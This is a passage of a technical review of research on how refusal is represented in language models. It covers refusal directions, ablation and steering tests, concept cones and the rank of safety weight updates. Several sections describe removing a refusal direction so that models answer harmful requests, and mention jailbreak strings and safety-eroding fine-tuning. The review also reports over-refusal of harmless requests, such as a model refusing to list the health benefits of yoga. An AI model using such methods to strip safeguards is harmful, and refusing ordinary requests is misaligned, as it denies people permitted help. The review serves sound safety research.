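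In Gemma 2 9B, directions from different samples of the same category had average cosine similarities between 0.975 and 0.990. Directions from different categories mostly had similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. The same-category comparison is weaker for small categories because their samples overlap more. With only 50 hate-speech prompts, for example, any two samples of 32 shared at least 14. Even so, the gap between 0.98 and 0.5 is far too large for sampling noise to explain.

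The directions formed two clusters, one for safety and content policy and the other for missing information and abilities. The researchers also used sparse autoencoders and found a small set of features common to the categories and a larger set specific to one or a few.

The directions for two categories can have a cosine of 0.5 even when the categories share nothing, if both directions are measured from the same benign mean. Ten of the eleven categories used the same pool of benign prompts. If the means of two categories and the benign prompts are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, so the two directions from the benign mean are 60 degrees apart and their cosine is 0.5. The same caution applies to over-refusal and harmful-prompt refusal in Llama, whose directions also share a benign group. Their cosine was 0.41 at layer 17 with five tasks and 0.67 with twelve.

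### Knowledge-based and safety-based refusals

Separate controls for each kind of refusal avoid this problem. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of four matched prompts. In each set, one prompt asks about something the model can't know, such as a detail about a fictional person, and another makes a similar request about a real and sensitive target. Each has its own control, a lightly edited version that the model should answer.

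For each of the two kinds of refusal, the researchers averaged the difference in activations between refused prompts and their controls to get a direction. They did this in Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and in a version of each that they had trained further on both kinds of refusal. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79. The extra training slightly lowered this similarity in all three model families.

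This is better evidence for a shared direction than the similarities among the eleven categories, but two of the researchers' choices favour finding agreement. They picked the layer where similarity was highest, although similarity remained high in later layers. They also kept only the sets in which all six models refused and answered as intended, which reduced 269 sets to 213 and left out ambiguous cases.

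Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto a common direction. This adds nothing to the cosine. The common direction bisects the angle between the two, so for a cosine of $c$ the projection is always

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}.$$

Two perpendicular directions, with no overlap at all, would have projections of 0.71.

In another test, a classifier trained to separate safety refusals from their controls sorted 80% to 86% of the knowledge prompts correctly. A classifier trained on the knowledge prompts sorted 58% to 63% of the safety prompts correctly, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers suggest that this difference arises because safety refusals depend more on the shared component. Another possibility is that the classifier trained on knowledge prompts may have learned to detect invented names, which would help little with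 requests about real targets.

The two kinds of refusal differed mainly in the last layers. There, the common direction favoured words such as "sorry" over words such as "sure", while the difference between the two directions separated words about availability from words about law and privacy.

### The share of safety data

The mix of training data could also affect the spectrum. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B on data containing between 0% and 100% safety examples. They report that more safety data concentrates the variance in the top principal component, and they attribute this to repetitive refusals in safety datasets. In one such dataset, only 4.8% of two-word sequences were distinct, compared with 20.5% in general training data.

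The score in the published table is the cosine similarity between a principal component of each model and the same component of the model trained without safety data, so it does not measure concentration. By the paper's definition, the component used is the third.

| Safety examples | Similarity of the component | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 63% |
| 20% | 0.91 | 79% |
| 40% | 0.85 | 84% |
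| 60% | 0.84 | 82% |
| 80% | 0.77 | 85% |
| 100% | 0.75 | 97% |

A falling cosine means that the component's direction changed, but the variance may be no more concentrated than before. For example, rotating the cloud with variances 9 and 1 by 41 degrees lowers the cosine to 0.75 but leaves the participation ratio at 1.22. Lower components can also turn easily, because a small change in the data can swap or mix the directions of components with nearly equal eigenvalues.

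The researchers chose the third component because TwoNN gave an intrinsic dimension of 2.98, which they rounded to 3. TwoNN was run on a matrix that stacked the activations from every layer, so the estimate describes how prompts are spread across the whole depth of a model and can't be used as the dimension of refusal at any single layer.

Their proposed remedy makes the claim even harder to interpret. The abstract describes an extra training loss that penalises concentrated variance, but the printed formula is the negative of the share of variance held by the top components, so minimising it would increase concentration. With this loss, the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model answered rose from 51% to 86%. If the researchers used the printed formula, false refusals fell as concentration increased, contrary to their explanation. The table does show that false refusals became more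 common as safety data increased, but the evidence on concentration is unreliable.

### From a spectrum to "refusal is low-dimensional"

The conclusion that refusal is low-dimensional does not follow from a small rank alone. The argument needs five premises:

1. The rows of the matrix differ because of refusal, and not because of topic, task or wording.
2. A reasonable measure gives a small value for that matrix.
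3. The value is small compared with the values for noise and for other behaviours.
4. The prompts represent all the kinds of refusal that the conclusion covers.
5. The directions with the most variance are the ones that produce refusals.

Few of the matrices measured isolate refusal. The components that Pan and colleagues linked to fictional framing and role play probably reflect the jailbreaks in their training set, and a model trained only on plainly worded harmful requests would probably not develop them. The peak near layer 20 may therefore partly reflect the number of jailbreak styles in the training set. Pan and colleagues expect the rank to rise with more varied training data. The matched prompts of Son and colleagues come closest to isolating refusal, but each refused prompt still differs from its control in the content that triggers the refusal.

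Whether the measured dimension is small depends on the measure and on whether the directions are centred. For example, suppose eleven unit-length refusal directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5 between every pair, roughly as in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. The matrix with these directions as its rows has one squared singular value of 6 and ten of 0.5.

| Measure | Value |
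|---|---|
| Stable rank, not centred | 1.8 |
| Participation ratio, not centred | 3.1 |
| Variance-threshold rank at 90%, not centred | 9 |
| Participation ratio, centred | 10 |

A researcher could cite the first row to argue that refusal has one main direction, or the last row to argue that each category has its own direction. Centring alone raises the participation ratio from 3.1 to 10, and it also greatly raised Nakamura's component counts for real activations.

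Few studies compare refusal with other behaviours. Pan and colleagues' supervised run consisted of one pass through 2,600 prompts in batches of 24, or about 108 small updates. Such brief training might produce a low-rank shift regardless of what the model learned. Training the same model to sort prompts by a harmless property, such as whether they are questions, would show whether a rank of 1 is related to safety.

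The result also depends on what counts as refusal. A single mean direction is stable from sample to sample within each of the eleven categories, but no single direction fits all of them well. A study that uses only plainly harmful requests can support a claim about refusing those requests, but not about declining a question because it is incomplete or because the model lacks the knowledge to answer it.

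The five studies also cover a narrow range of models. Their main measurements come from open-weight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with about 1 billion to 9 billion parameters. None measured a closed frontier model; the methods require direct access to activations, which outside researchers normally can't get. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* makes no claim about models with 70 billion parameters or more, where additional internal circuitry might separate behaviours that overlap in smaller models.

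For these smaller models, the evidence supports the narrower conclusion that knowledge-based and safety-based refusals have similar mean directions, while other categories have stable but clearly different ones. Activations vary around those means in many more directions, most of which may have nothing to do with refusal.

No spectrum can settle the fifth premise. Maskey and colleagues likewise distinguish whether one principal direction summarises a set of activations well from whether changing one direction changes what the model does.

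## Testing whether the measured directions control refusal

Researchers use two tests to find out whether a direction controls refusal. In ablation, they remove the part of each activation that lies along the direction and check whether the model still refuses harmful requests. In activation addition, they push the activations for harmless requests along the direction and check whether the model begins to refuse.

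A simple model of refusal shows why variance can't replace either test. Suppose the later layers compute a refusal score $g \cdot x$ from an activation $x$, and $r$ is a direction of length 1. Adding $\alpha$ units of $r$ raises the score by $\alpha\,(g \cdot r)$, and ablating $r$ lowers it by $(x \cdot r)(g \cdot r)$, where $g \cdot r$ is the score's sensitivity to the direction and $x \cdot r$ is how much of the direction the activation contains. Variance measures only how much $x \cdot r$ differs across prompts. If the sensitivity is zero, adding or ablating $r$ doesn't change the score, however high the variance. If every prompt has $x \cdot r = 10$, the variance is zero, but ablation still lowers every prompt's score by $10\,(g \cdot r)$.

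In *Variance Is Not Importance*, a study of model compression, Salfati (2026) defines a direction's importance as its variance times its sensitivity. Like Quemy, Salfati found that the directions with the most variance are not enough to preserve GPT-2's predictions. The definition doesn't explain this result, because sensitivity was about the same in every direction, so importance would follow variance.

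Variance can still matter for ablation, because there is little to remove along a direction where every activation is close to zero. In vision-language models, *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) found that the variance along a direction predicted how large an effect ablating it had, while the direction's accuracy at detecting harmful inputs did not. This pattern does not always hold, since ablating the coordinate with the least variance stops the refusals in the artificial model with 501 coordinates.

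### One controlling direction in 13 models

Arditi and colleagues ran both tests on 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They used 100 harmful requests for ablation and 100 harmless ones for addition. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of the harmful requests and typically answered the harmless ones. Ablating one direction per model lowered the refusal rate and led to harmful answers, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

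Ablation changed the MMLU score of the largest model in each family by no more than 1.4 points, which suggests that it does not stop refusals only by damaging the model. If it did, it would be weak evidence that the directions control refusal. Scores on TruthfulQA fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. That benchmark includes questions about misinformation and conspiracy theories, which Arditi and colleagues suggest are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss.

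They also found evidence without editing activations. In Qwen 1.8B, a string of text that stopped the model from refusing also suppressed the direction, whereas random text of the same length did not. This result covers only one string and one model, but it suggests the direction plays a part in the model's normal processing.

The finding shows that a single direction can control refusal, but not that refusal activations have a participation ratio or intrinsic dimension of 1. A difference of means is always a single vector, however many directions the activations vary in. The researchers describe their result as an existence proof, so it doesn't show that the direction is unique. They also say that the direction's meaning is unclear and that it might represent harm or danger instead of refusal.

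In Llama 2 7B, the effect of ablating the direction also depended on the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation). With the direction ablated, the model gave harmful answers to 79.9% of the HarmBench requests without a system prompt and 22.6% with its default one. The system prompt made little difference for Qwen 7B.

### Cones of refusal directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used optimisation, rather than averaging activations, to search for directions that passed both tests and whose ablation left answers to harmless prompts nearly unchanged. Ablating these directions lowered TruthfulQA scores 40% less, on average, than ablating the difference of means. In Gemma 2 9B, the score fell from 61.1 to 56.7 instead of 52.8. This suggests that the difference of means includes something besides refusal.

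They then searched for whole regions of such directions. A concept cone with perpendicular basis vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ is the set of all combinations

$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

apart from zero. The weights can't be negative, because reversing a direction that strengthens refusal would weaken it. To check a cone, the researchers drew 256 directions from it and tested each one.

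They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension increased, so the count has no sharp cut-off. In the Qwen family, this decline was faster in smaller models. The researchers suggest that larger models have more room for separate directions, as the 14B model's activations have 5,120 coordinates and the 1.5B model's have 1,536.

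A single direction can control refusal even when it is one of many in a five-dimensional cone, as a small example shows. Suppose a model adds up five coordinates of an activation and refuses when the total is above 9. Harmful prompts have a value of 2 in each coordinate, for a total of 10, and harmless prompts have zeros. Ablating any one coordinate lowers the total for harmful prompts to 8, so the model stops refusing. Adding 10 to any one coordinate of a harmless prompt raises its total to 10, so the model refuses. All five perpendicular directions therefore pass both the ablation test and the addition test, as does every other direction in the cone they form.

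The refusal direction, which points equally along all five coordinates, also passes the test. The steering dimension is 1 because one direction is enough to control refusal. The cone has five dimensions because each of five perpendicular directions is enough on its own, even though the model computes only one quantity, the total of the five coordinates.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) makes a more general version of this argument. For small changes, the effect on a model's output is approximately $Jv$, where $v$ is the added vector and $J$ is a matrix. If $Jv_0 = 0$ for some other vector $v_0$, then $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect, so we can't tell from the model's behaviour which is the "real" direction. In the five-coordinate example, adding $(1, -1, 0, 0, 0)$ leaves the total unchanged, and adding it to the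 direction for coordinate 2 gives the direction for coordinate 1.

The experiments covered five traits, including formality and politeness, but not refusal. Adding a random perpendicular vector to a steering vector made little difference to the traits in the model's answers. Vectors from two extraction methods also produced similar trait scores, although the cosine similarities between them ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. This comparison is less convincing because the scores would also be similar if neither vector had much effect.

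### Representational independence

If two directions are perpendicular, ablating one leaves the amount of the other unchanged at that point in the model. For a direction $v$ of length 1 and a perpendicular direction $r$,

$$r \cdot \big(x - (v \cdot x)\,v\big) = r \cdot x.$$

Two perpendicular directions can still interact in later layers. Suppose a layer reads coordinate 1 and adds a copy of its value to coordinate 2. Ablating coordinate 1 before that layer also prevents the copy, so coordinate 2 ends up smaller.

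Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B that is perpendicular to the difference-of-means direction. When they ran the model on 128 harmful prompts, ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter criterion. Two directions are representationally independent over a set of layers if ablating either one doesn't change the cosine similarity between the activations and the other at any layer in the set. They then searched for directions while penalising any such change. They still found several that were nearly independent of the difference of means and of each other, and ablating any one of them suppressed refusal far more often than ablating a random direction. Directions found later tended to have weaker effects. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several together suppressed more refusals than ablating one, though the gains diminished.

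The researchers conclude that several independent mechanisms produce refusal, but the five-coordinate example would give the same results with only one mechanism. Ablating coordinate 1 leaves the other four values unchanged, and in a realistic activation with thousands of other coordinates, it would also barely change the cosines. The five directions would then nearly meet the criterion, even though the model uses all of them to compute one total. Ablating more of them would lower the total further, from 8 to 6 to 4, so the model would stop refusing increasingly harmful prompts. To show that the mechanisms are separate, researchers would have to trace what later layers do with each direction.

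Wollschläger and colleagues also acknowledge that they optimised every direction using the same example answers and refusals. They may therefore have missed mechanisms that produce other kinds of reply.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate directions

Two directions can also both control refusal because one represents an earlier step than the other. A model might first compute a signal that a request is harmful and then use it to compute a refusal signal. Adding either signal would produce a refusal, and weakening the harmfulness signal would also weaken the refusal signal.

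Zhao and colleagues computed the harmfulness and refusal directions at different token positions. The two directions had a low cosine similarity, around 0.1 in Llama 2 7B. By comparison, the activations for refused prompts had an average similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction. Adding either direction could still make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3 8B, the harmfulness direction made the model refuse up to 94% of them, and the refusal direction up to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in Llama 2 and Qwen2.

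To separate harmfulness from refusal, the researchers told the model to answer "Certainly" if a request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. The model normally answered "No" for harmless requests. Adding the harmfulness direction shifted these answers towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction moved the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

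The opposite effects are good evidence that the directions do different things. They are weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged, because "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal. The refusal direction could make that word more likely whatever the model had concluded about harm. Neutral answers such as "A" and "B" would test this better.

### Steering dimension and other kinds of refusal

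Addition and ablation can also give different counts of the directions that control refusal. Suppose a model refuses when either coordinate 1 or coordinate 2 is above 1. Harmful requests have the values (3, 0), and requests with missing information have (0, 3). Adding 3 to either coordinate makes the model refuse any request, so one direction is enough to induce refusal. Ablating coordinate 1 stops only the refusals of harmful requests, and stopping both kinds of refusal requires ablating two directions.

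Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found a similar asymmetry in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* when they tested their eleven category directions on 200 prompts, half of which the model refused before any intervention. In Gemma 2 9B, adding any of the eleven directions raised the refusal rate to at least 92% for both harmful and harmless prompts. The directions differed mainly in how they made the model refuse. The direction from requests that treat the model as a person led to replies about not being human, while the direction from incomplete requests led to short expressions of confusion.

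Joad and colleagues compare the eleven directions to a single control knob, but differences between directions are hard to see when a model refuses nearly every prompt. The direction for incomplete requests was also an exception in Qwen 7B. Adding it at the reported strength had almost no effect, leaving the refusal rates at 50% and 47%.

Ablation gave less uniform results. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still refused about 30% to 50% of prompts in categories unrelated to safety. On a pooled set of prompts in Gemma, removing any single category's direction suppressed at most about 14% of refusals, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven categories suppressed 81%. This suggests a shared component that the individual directions capture poorly. Removing the safety direction suppressed only 1.8% of refusals in the pooled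 test, which is hard to reconcile with its reported effect on safety refusals.

Wang and colleagues measured the steering dimension of refusal in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B by testing sets of one, two, three and five directions from contrast matrices and looking for the point where control stopped improving. They counted a reply as a success only if it was coherent and showed the intended change.

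For safety refusal, one direction was nearly as effective as five in both models, and it worked for both addition and ablation. On this measure, safety refusal has a steering dimension of 1, which agrees with what Arditi and colleagues found.

The researchers also report that different directions gave comparable control. In Qwen, a single direction worked whether it came from the average difference, the uncentred matrix or principal component analysis (PCA), which centres the matrix first. In Llama, only the first two methods worked. PCA's failure there is unsurprising, because centring subtracts the refusal direction from every row. Its success in Qwen could mean that a different direction also controls refusal, or that prompts vary in how far their activations extend along the refusal direction, in which case PCA would recover the same direction. The cosine similarity between the vectors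 would help distinguish these explanations.

By contrast, even five directions did not reliably control what Wang and colleagues call refusal in general contexts, where an instruction tells the model to refuse every request, however harmless. They took the directions for this behaviour from pairs of replies to the same harmless question, one refusing and one answering. Ablation had little effect on Llama in any of the four settings tested. In Qwen, it changed whether the model refused but also made many replies incoherent. The directions from safety refusal also did little to suppress this kind of refusal.

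A better method might still find five directions that control instructed refusal, so this result does not prove that it needs more. The two sets of directions also came from different points in the conversation. For safety refusal, the researchers recorded activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had replied. For instructed refusal, they recorded them at the end of a completed reply, where the activation may mostly reflect the text already written rather than the decision to refuse. Recording both at the same position would show how much of the difference comes from the behaviour itself.

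Instructed refusal may be harder to suppress because the instruction stays in the prompt. Attention can carry information from it to every new token, so the model may not need the signal it learned in safety training. The system prompt's effect on Llama 2 could have a similar cause, although Arditi and colleagues found that the prompt's wording did not fully explain the effect.

### Variance order and causal order

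Nakamura tested the common assumption among researchers that the first principal component matters most, the second next, and so on. Nakamura ablated principal components of the difference between each aligned model's activations and its base model's, with the chat template matched. The 100 harmful prompts used in the test were not used to compute the components. As a control, Nakamura ablated the same number of random directions.

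The table shows the percentage of prompts refused. Without ablation, Llama 3.1 8B refused 97% and Qwen 2.5 7B refused 96%.

| Components ablated | Llama | Llama, random directions | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 97 | 92 |
| 3 | 80 | 94 | 54 |
| 5 | 92 | 93 | 24 |
| 10 | 66 | 96 | 6 |
| 20 | 10 | 87 | 1 |
| 50 | 3 | 95 | 1 |

In Gemma 2 9B, ablating the first component alone reduced refusals from 99% to zero. Qwen needed about ten components and Llama about twenty, so the number needed varies widely even among models of similar size.

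The Llama results also show that a component's rank by variance does not predict its effect. When Nakamura ablated the components one at a time, the first lowered the refusal rate to 84%, and the third, fourth and fifth each lowered it to 94%. The second had almost no effect, leaving the rate at 99%, even though it has more variance than the three after it.

Ablating five components together also left more refusals than ablating three. Ablating any one of the five alone did not noticeably increase refusals, so the increase probably depends on how the components interact. Part of it could be chance, with 100 prompts per condition.

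Wang and colleagues found that one direction controls safety refusal in Llama 3.1 8B, the same model in which Nakamura had to ablate about twenty components. The two results are compatible because the number of components depends on the matrix they come from. In Llama, the top component of Nakamura's matrix had an average cosine similarity of 0.34 with the refusal direction, so it captured about 11% of that direction's squared length, and the rest was spread over other components.

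Lowering the threshold in the five-coordinate example from 9 to 5 has the same effect. Ablating the refusal direction still stops refusals, but ablating coordinates one at a time stops them only after three are removed. The two studies also intervened at different layers, so the choice of matrix may not explain the whole difference.

The result for Gemma is harder to interpret. Its first component had an average cosine similarity of just 0.39 with the refusal direction, yet ablating it eliminated every refusal. The component could be another direction that controls refusal, like those in a concept cone. But ablating a direction with so much variance could also disrupt the model's output more broadly. Nakamura counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of 15 phrases, so gibberish would count as a non-refusal.

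A check of this scoring covered only Llama. Nakamura reports that a language-model judge agreed with the phrase count on all 150 replies examined, but also describes seven replies that contained a refusal phrase and still complied, on which the two methods should have disagreed.

Ablating random directions doesn't rule out general disruption either, because three random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space hold about 0.07% of the variance on average, so removing them barely changes the activations. *Compositional Unalignment* uses a stricter control, ablating the fifth to eighth principal components to measure the effect of removing high-variance directions other than the leading ones. It also checks whether the replies are coherent, because an automatic judge can mistake gibberish for an unsafe answer.

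## Measuring how spread out a weight update is

Safety training produces refusal by changing a model's weights, so researchers also measure how many directions that change uses. One method restricts training to a few random directions in weight space and finds how many it needs to succeed. Another lets training change every weight, then summarises the singular values of the update. The results can differ by a factor of thousands for the same model, because restricted training measures how plentiful solutions are, while the singular values describe the one solution that training found.

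### Training in a random subspace

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, wrote all $D$ weights of a network as one long vector $\theta$ and trained only $d$ numbers, here called $\varphi$:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + P\varphi.$$

The vector $\theta_0$ holds the starting weights, and $P$ is a fixed random matrix with $D$ rows and $d$ columns. Training starts from $\varphi = 0$, which gives the original network. The researchers repeated the training with increasing values of $d$ until the network performed well enough. The final value of $d$ is the subspace-training dimension.

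Their toy example has 1,000 weights in ten groups of 100. The first group must sum to 1, the second to 2, and so on. With only ten conditions, the weights can move from any solution in 990 independent directions and still meet them all. Ten random directions are almost always enough to reach a solution, and nine almost never are, so the intrinsic dimension is 10.

A real network rarely reaches zero error, so the method needs a performance cut-off. Li and colleagues first required performance indistinguishable from full training, but the resulting dimension varied widely and was sometimes close to $D$. They settled on 90% of full performance, which is less sensitive to small changes in accuracy. By this criterion, a network with 199,210 weights that classifies handwritten digits had a dimension of about 750, or 0.4% of the number of weights. Across 20 networks for the same task, the number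 of weights varied by a factor of 24 but the dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33, because the extra weights mostly added more ways to solve the task.

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied the same equation to language models, with the pre-trained weights as $\theta_0$. On the task of deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases, RoBERTa-Large, which has hundreds of millions of weights, reached 90% of its full fine-tuning accuracy with 207 trainable numbers, while the smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608. These counts come from a version of the method that also learns a scale for each layer. Without the scales, RoBERTa-Large needed 322. Larger pre-trained models generally needed fewer trainable numbers.

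Applying the 90% criterion to refusal would require a score that includes harmless prompts, because a model that refuses everything does perfectly on harmful ones. The result would also depend on how the model behaves before the training stage being measured. In Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning had already brought unsafe answers down to 3.0% before preference training began. The preference stage would therefore meet the criterion for safe answers at $d = 0$, giving it a dimension of zero whatever the model learned from it.

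*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) turns the procedure into a mathematical definition. The dimension of a set of solutions is the smallest $d$ for which a random $d$-dimensional plane, which need not pass through the origin, meets the set with probability 1. If the set is flat, this equals the number of independent conditions, as in the toy example. If the set is bounded, the dimension is the total number of weights, however big the set is. In two dimensions, for example, a random line crosses any given line with probability 1 but can miss a disc of any size.

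Araya and colleagues therefore suggest relaxed versions that require only a high probability of meeting the set, or that also accept near-solutions, as the 90% criterion does. The measured dimension depends on the chosen tolerance and on the optimiser, which may fail to find a solution that the subspace contains.

### One direction at full rank

Suppose a task requires only that the entries of a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix sum to a certain value. This is one condition, so the subspace-training dimension is 1. Training along one random direction means choosing a random matrix $G$ and adjusting a single number, $\varphi$, so that the update is $\varphi G$. A random matrix has full rank, so the update changes the weight matrix in all 4,096 directions, with a participation ratio of about 2,048 and a stable rank of about 1,024. If the random direction covers every matrix in the model, adjusting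 $\varphi$ makes a full-rank change to each of them.

A task can also have a high intrinsic dimension even when a low-rank update solves it. If a rank-1 update led to the only solution, a random subspace would almost surely miss it unless the subspace included all 16.8 million dimensions. The finding that 207 numbers were enough for RoBERTa-Large therefore doesn't imply that ordinary fine-tuning produces low-rank updates.

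The participation ratio of $G$ follows the earlier formula for random points, $mn/(m+n)$ for $m$ rows and $n$ columns. A similar formula gives the stable rank:

$$\text{stable rank} \approx \frac{mn}{\left(\sqrt m + \sqrt n\right)^2}.$$

For a square matrix, the two values are a half and a quarter of the maximum rank. These are the noise baselines, the values the measures take when a matrix has no structure.

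### An instruction-tuned model compared with noise

Altaf fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B on 10,000 examples of instructions and answers. The table compares the earlier figures for this update with two baselines. For the noise baseline, he subtracted one random initialisation of the same model from another. All figures are shares of the maximum rank, averaged over 168 attention and MLP matrices. The simple count is the share of singular values that are at least 1% of the largest.

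| Measure | Update | Noise | Pre-trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple count | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Entropy effective rank, singular-value shares | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Variance-threshold rank, 90% | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Participation ratio | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Stable rank | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.18 |

The update looks almost like noise by the simple count, but its participation ratio is about half that of noise, and its stable rank is 4.5 times lower. The measures differ because the update has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. The strongest direction holds 4.2% of the sum of squared singular values, compared with 0.6% for noise, but most of the sum is in the tail.

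The stable rank of noise depends on the matrix's shape. In this model, it is 0.25 for the query matrices in attention, which are 896 by 896, and 0.54 for the value matrices, which are 128 by 896. Comparing raw stable ranks would therefore make value matrices look about twice as spread out as query matrices even if neither had any structure. The update's stable rank was below the noise value in both, at 0.03 for the query matrices and 0.25 for the value matrices.

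Almost any product of training has some structure, so noise is an easy baseline to beat. Altaf also compares the update with the pre-trained weights, a harder baseline. On average, the update is more concentrated than these weights too, although the two have about the same stable rank in one type of MLP matrix.

Measuring the full weight matrix before and after training tells us much less than measuring the update, because the matrix's effective rank can stay almost the same whether an update produces a working chat model or a ruined one. Wu and colleagues (2025) had argued that post-training is superficial because it barely changes the entropy effective rank of the full matrices. Altaf confirmed that the change is tiny, at 0.13% in Qwen3-0.6B. He then added a random update of the same size to the base model. This changed the effective rank by 0.5%, but it cut the model's accuracy on GSM8K,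 a set of school maths problems, from 59.5% to between 4% and 5%.

### Swapped preferences and scrambled text

A concentrated update would be evidence about instruction training only if other kinds of training left a different pattern. Altaf trained the same model on Wikipedia articles, on Python code, and on Wikipedia articles with the words of each document shuffled, using about the same number of tokens each time. He also trained the instruction-tuned model further with DPO on 10,000 pairs of answers. A control run used the same pairs but swapped the better and worse answers in a random half of them, which leaves no overall preference to learn.

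| Training | Participation ratio | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.38 | 0.097 |
| Wikipedia | 0.37 | 0.093 |
| Python code | 0.37 | 0.094 |
| DPO | 0.30 | 0.053 |
| DPO with half the labels swapped | 0.30 | 0.055 |
| Scrambled Wikipedia | 0.20 | 0.042 |

The stable rank for instruction training does not stand out from those for Wikipedia or code. A second run with a different seed and data sample changed these three values by at most 0.0014. In a second model, SmolLM2-360M, the kind of data made a clearer difference, but instruction training still fell between Wikipedia and code.

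The two DPO updates have nearly the same spectrum and point in similar directions. Altaf measured how far the 16 strongest directions of two updates overlap, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones about 0.04. The real and swapped runs overlapped by 0.27, and two runs with real labels by 0.28. Yet the models had learned different things. On new pairs, the model trained on real labels preferred the better answer 65% of the time, compared with 51% for the model trained on swapped labels.

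This comparison would be more convincing if the preference training had been stronger. The DPO loss starts at log 2, or 0.693, and averaged 0.69 over the run with real labels. Much of both updates may come from exposure to the same text, so longer or more effective training could make them differ more.

Training on scrambled text gave the most concentrated update in both models. In SmolLM2, a single direction accounted for 21% of the total. A model can learn little from such text beyond word frequencies, and Altaf has no explanation for the result. He tested whether the strongest direction mainly makes frequent words more likely, but the instruction and code updates showed the same tendency. A low participation ratio or stable rank alone therefore does not show that training made a targeted change.

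The instruction examples and preference pairs in these runs were general-purpose, so we can't tell from this experiment whether training on refusals alone would produce a distinctive spectrum. It does show that a concentrated update, by itself, is poor evidence of alignment training.

### Which inputs a safety update affects

The singular value decomposition of an update provides more than a spectrum. It writes the update as a sum of terms $\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$, and for an input activation $a$ each term adds

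$$\sigma_i\,(v_i \cdot a)\,u_i$$

to the layer's output. The input direction $v_i$ determines which activations the term responds to, and the output direction $u_i$ determines what it adds.

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, used this decomposition to study small transformers trained on an artificial language. Each input combined a task with some material, and the combination determined whether the input was unsafe, just as "design" is harmless with "cycle" but not with "bomb". Safety training taught the model to answer unsafe inputs with one fixed token and to perform the task as usual for safe inputs.

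The researchers examined how this training changed the first weight matrix of the MLP in the last layers. Unsafe inputs strongly activated the top few terms of the update, while safe inputs barely activated any. Successful jailbreak inputs produced activations similar to those of safe inputs, which may explain why they succeeded. When the researchers scaled the update beyond its trained size, the version trained with supervised examples became more resistant to jailbreaks and still did well on safe inputs.

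They also found that the update's output directions lay mostly outside the space that the original matrix could produce. But if a matrix has four times as many outputs as inputs, as is common in the first layer of an MLP, its outputs fill at most a quarter of the available dimensions. Even a random direction would have about 87% of its length outside that space. The comparison with ordinary instruction tuning is more informative, since the output directions of its updates lay outside the space to a much smaller degree.

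Real safety training may produce less clear-cut results. In the artificial language, every refusal is the same token, so the model has only one new output to learn. This may also be why one component came to account for 62% of the variance of unsafe activations (a stable rank of about 1.6), compared with 12% for safe ones (about 8.3). Jain and colleagues repeated parts of the analysis on Llama 2 and Llama 3, but they compared pre-trained models with chat models, so the update also includes everything else the models learned in chat training.

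### The low-rank hypothesis

Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, proposed that the top few directions of an alignment update are responsible for a model's safety, and that later fine-tuning weakens safety by counteracting them. They trained Llama 2 7B with DPO on 65,600 examples from a dataset about helpful and harmless answers, then added only the top $r$ directions of each matrix's update to the base model. An $r$ of 6 was the smallest at which harmful requests succeeded about as rarely as in the fully trained model.

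Perin and colleagues call this number the effective rank, a term that already has other meanings. It depends on how the model behaves, not on the shape of the spectrum, so it is closer to steering dimension than to participation ratio. It also applies to each matrix separately. Llama 2 7B has 224 attention and MLP matrices, so keeping six directions in each leaves more than 1,300 directions across the model.

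Although six directions are enough, the others may still play a part, because a different set might also have been enough. The criterion also counts only successful attacks, so a truncated model would pass even if it refused every request or produced gibberish. Researchers therefore need to check its answers to harmless prompts as well.

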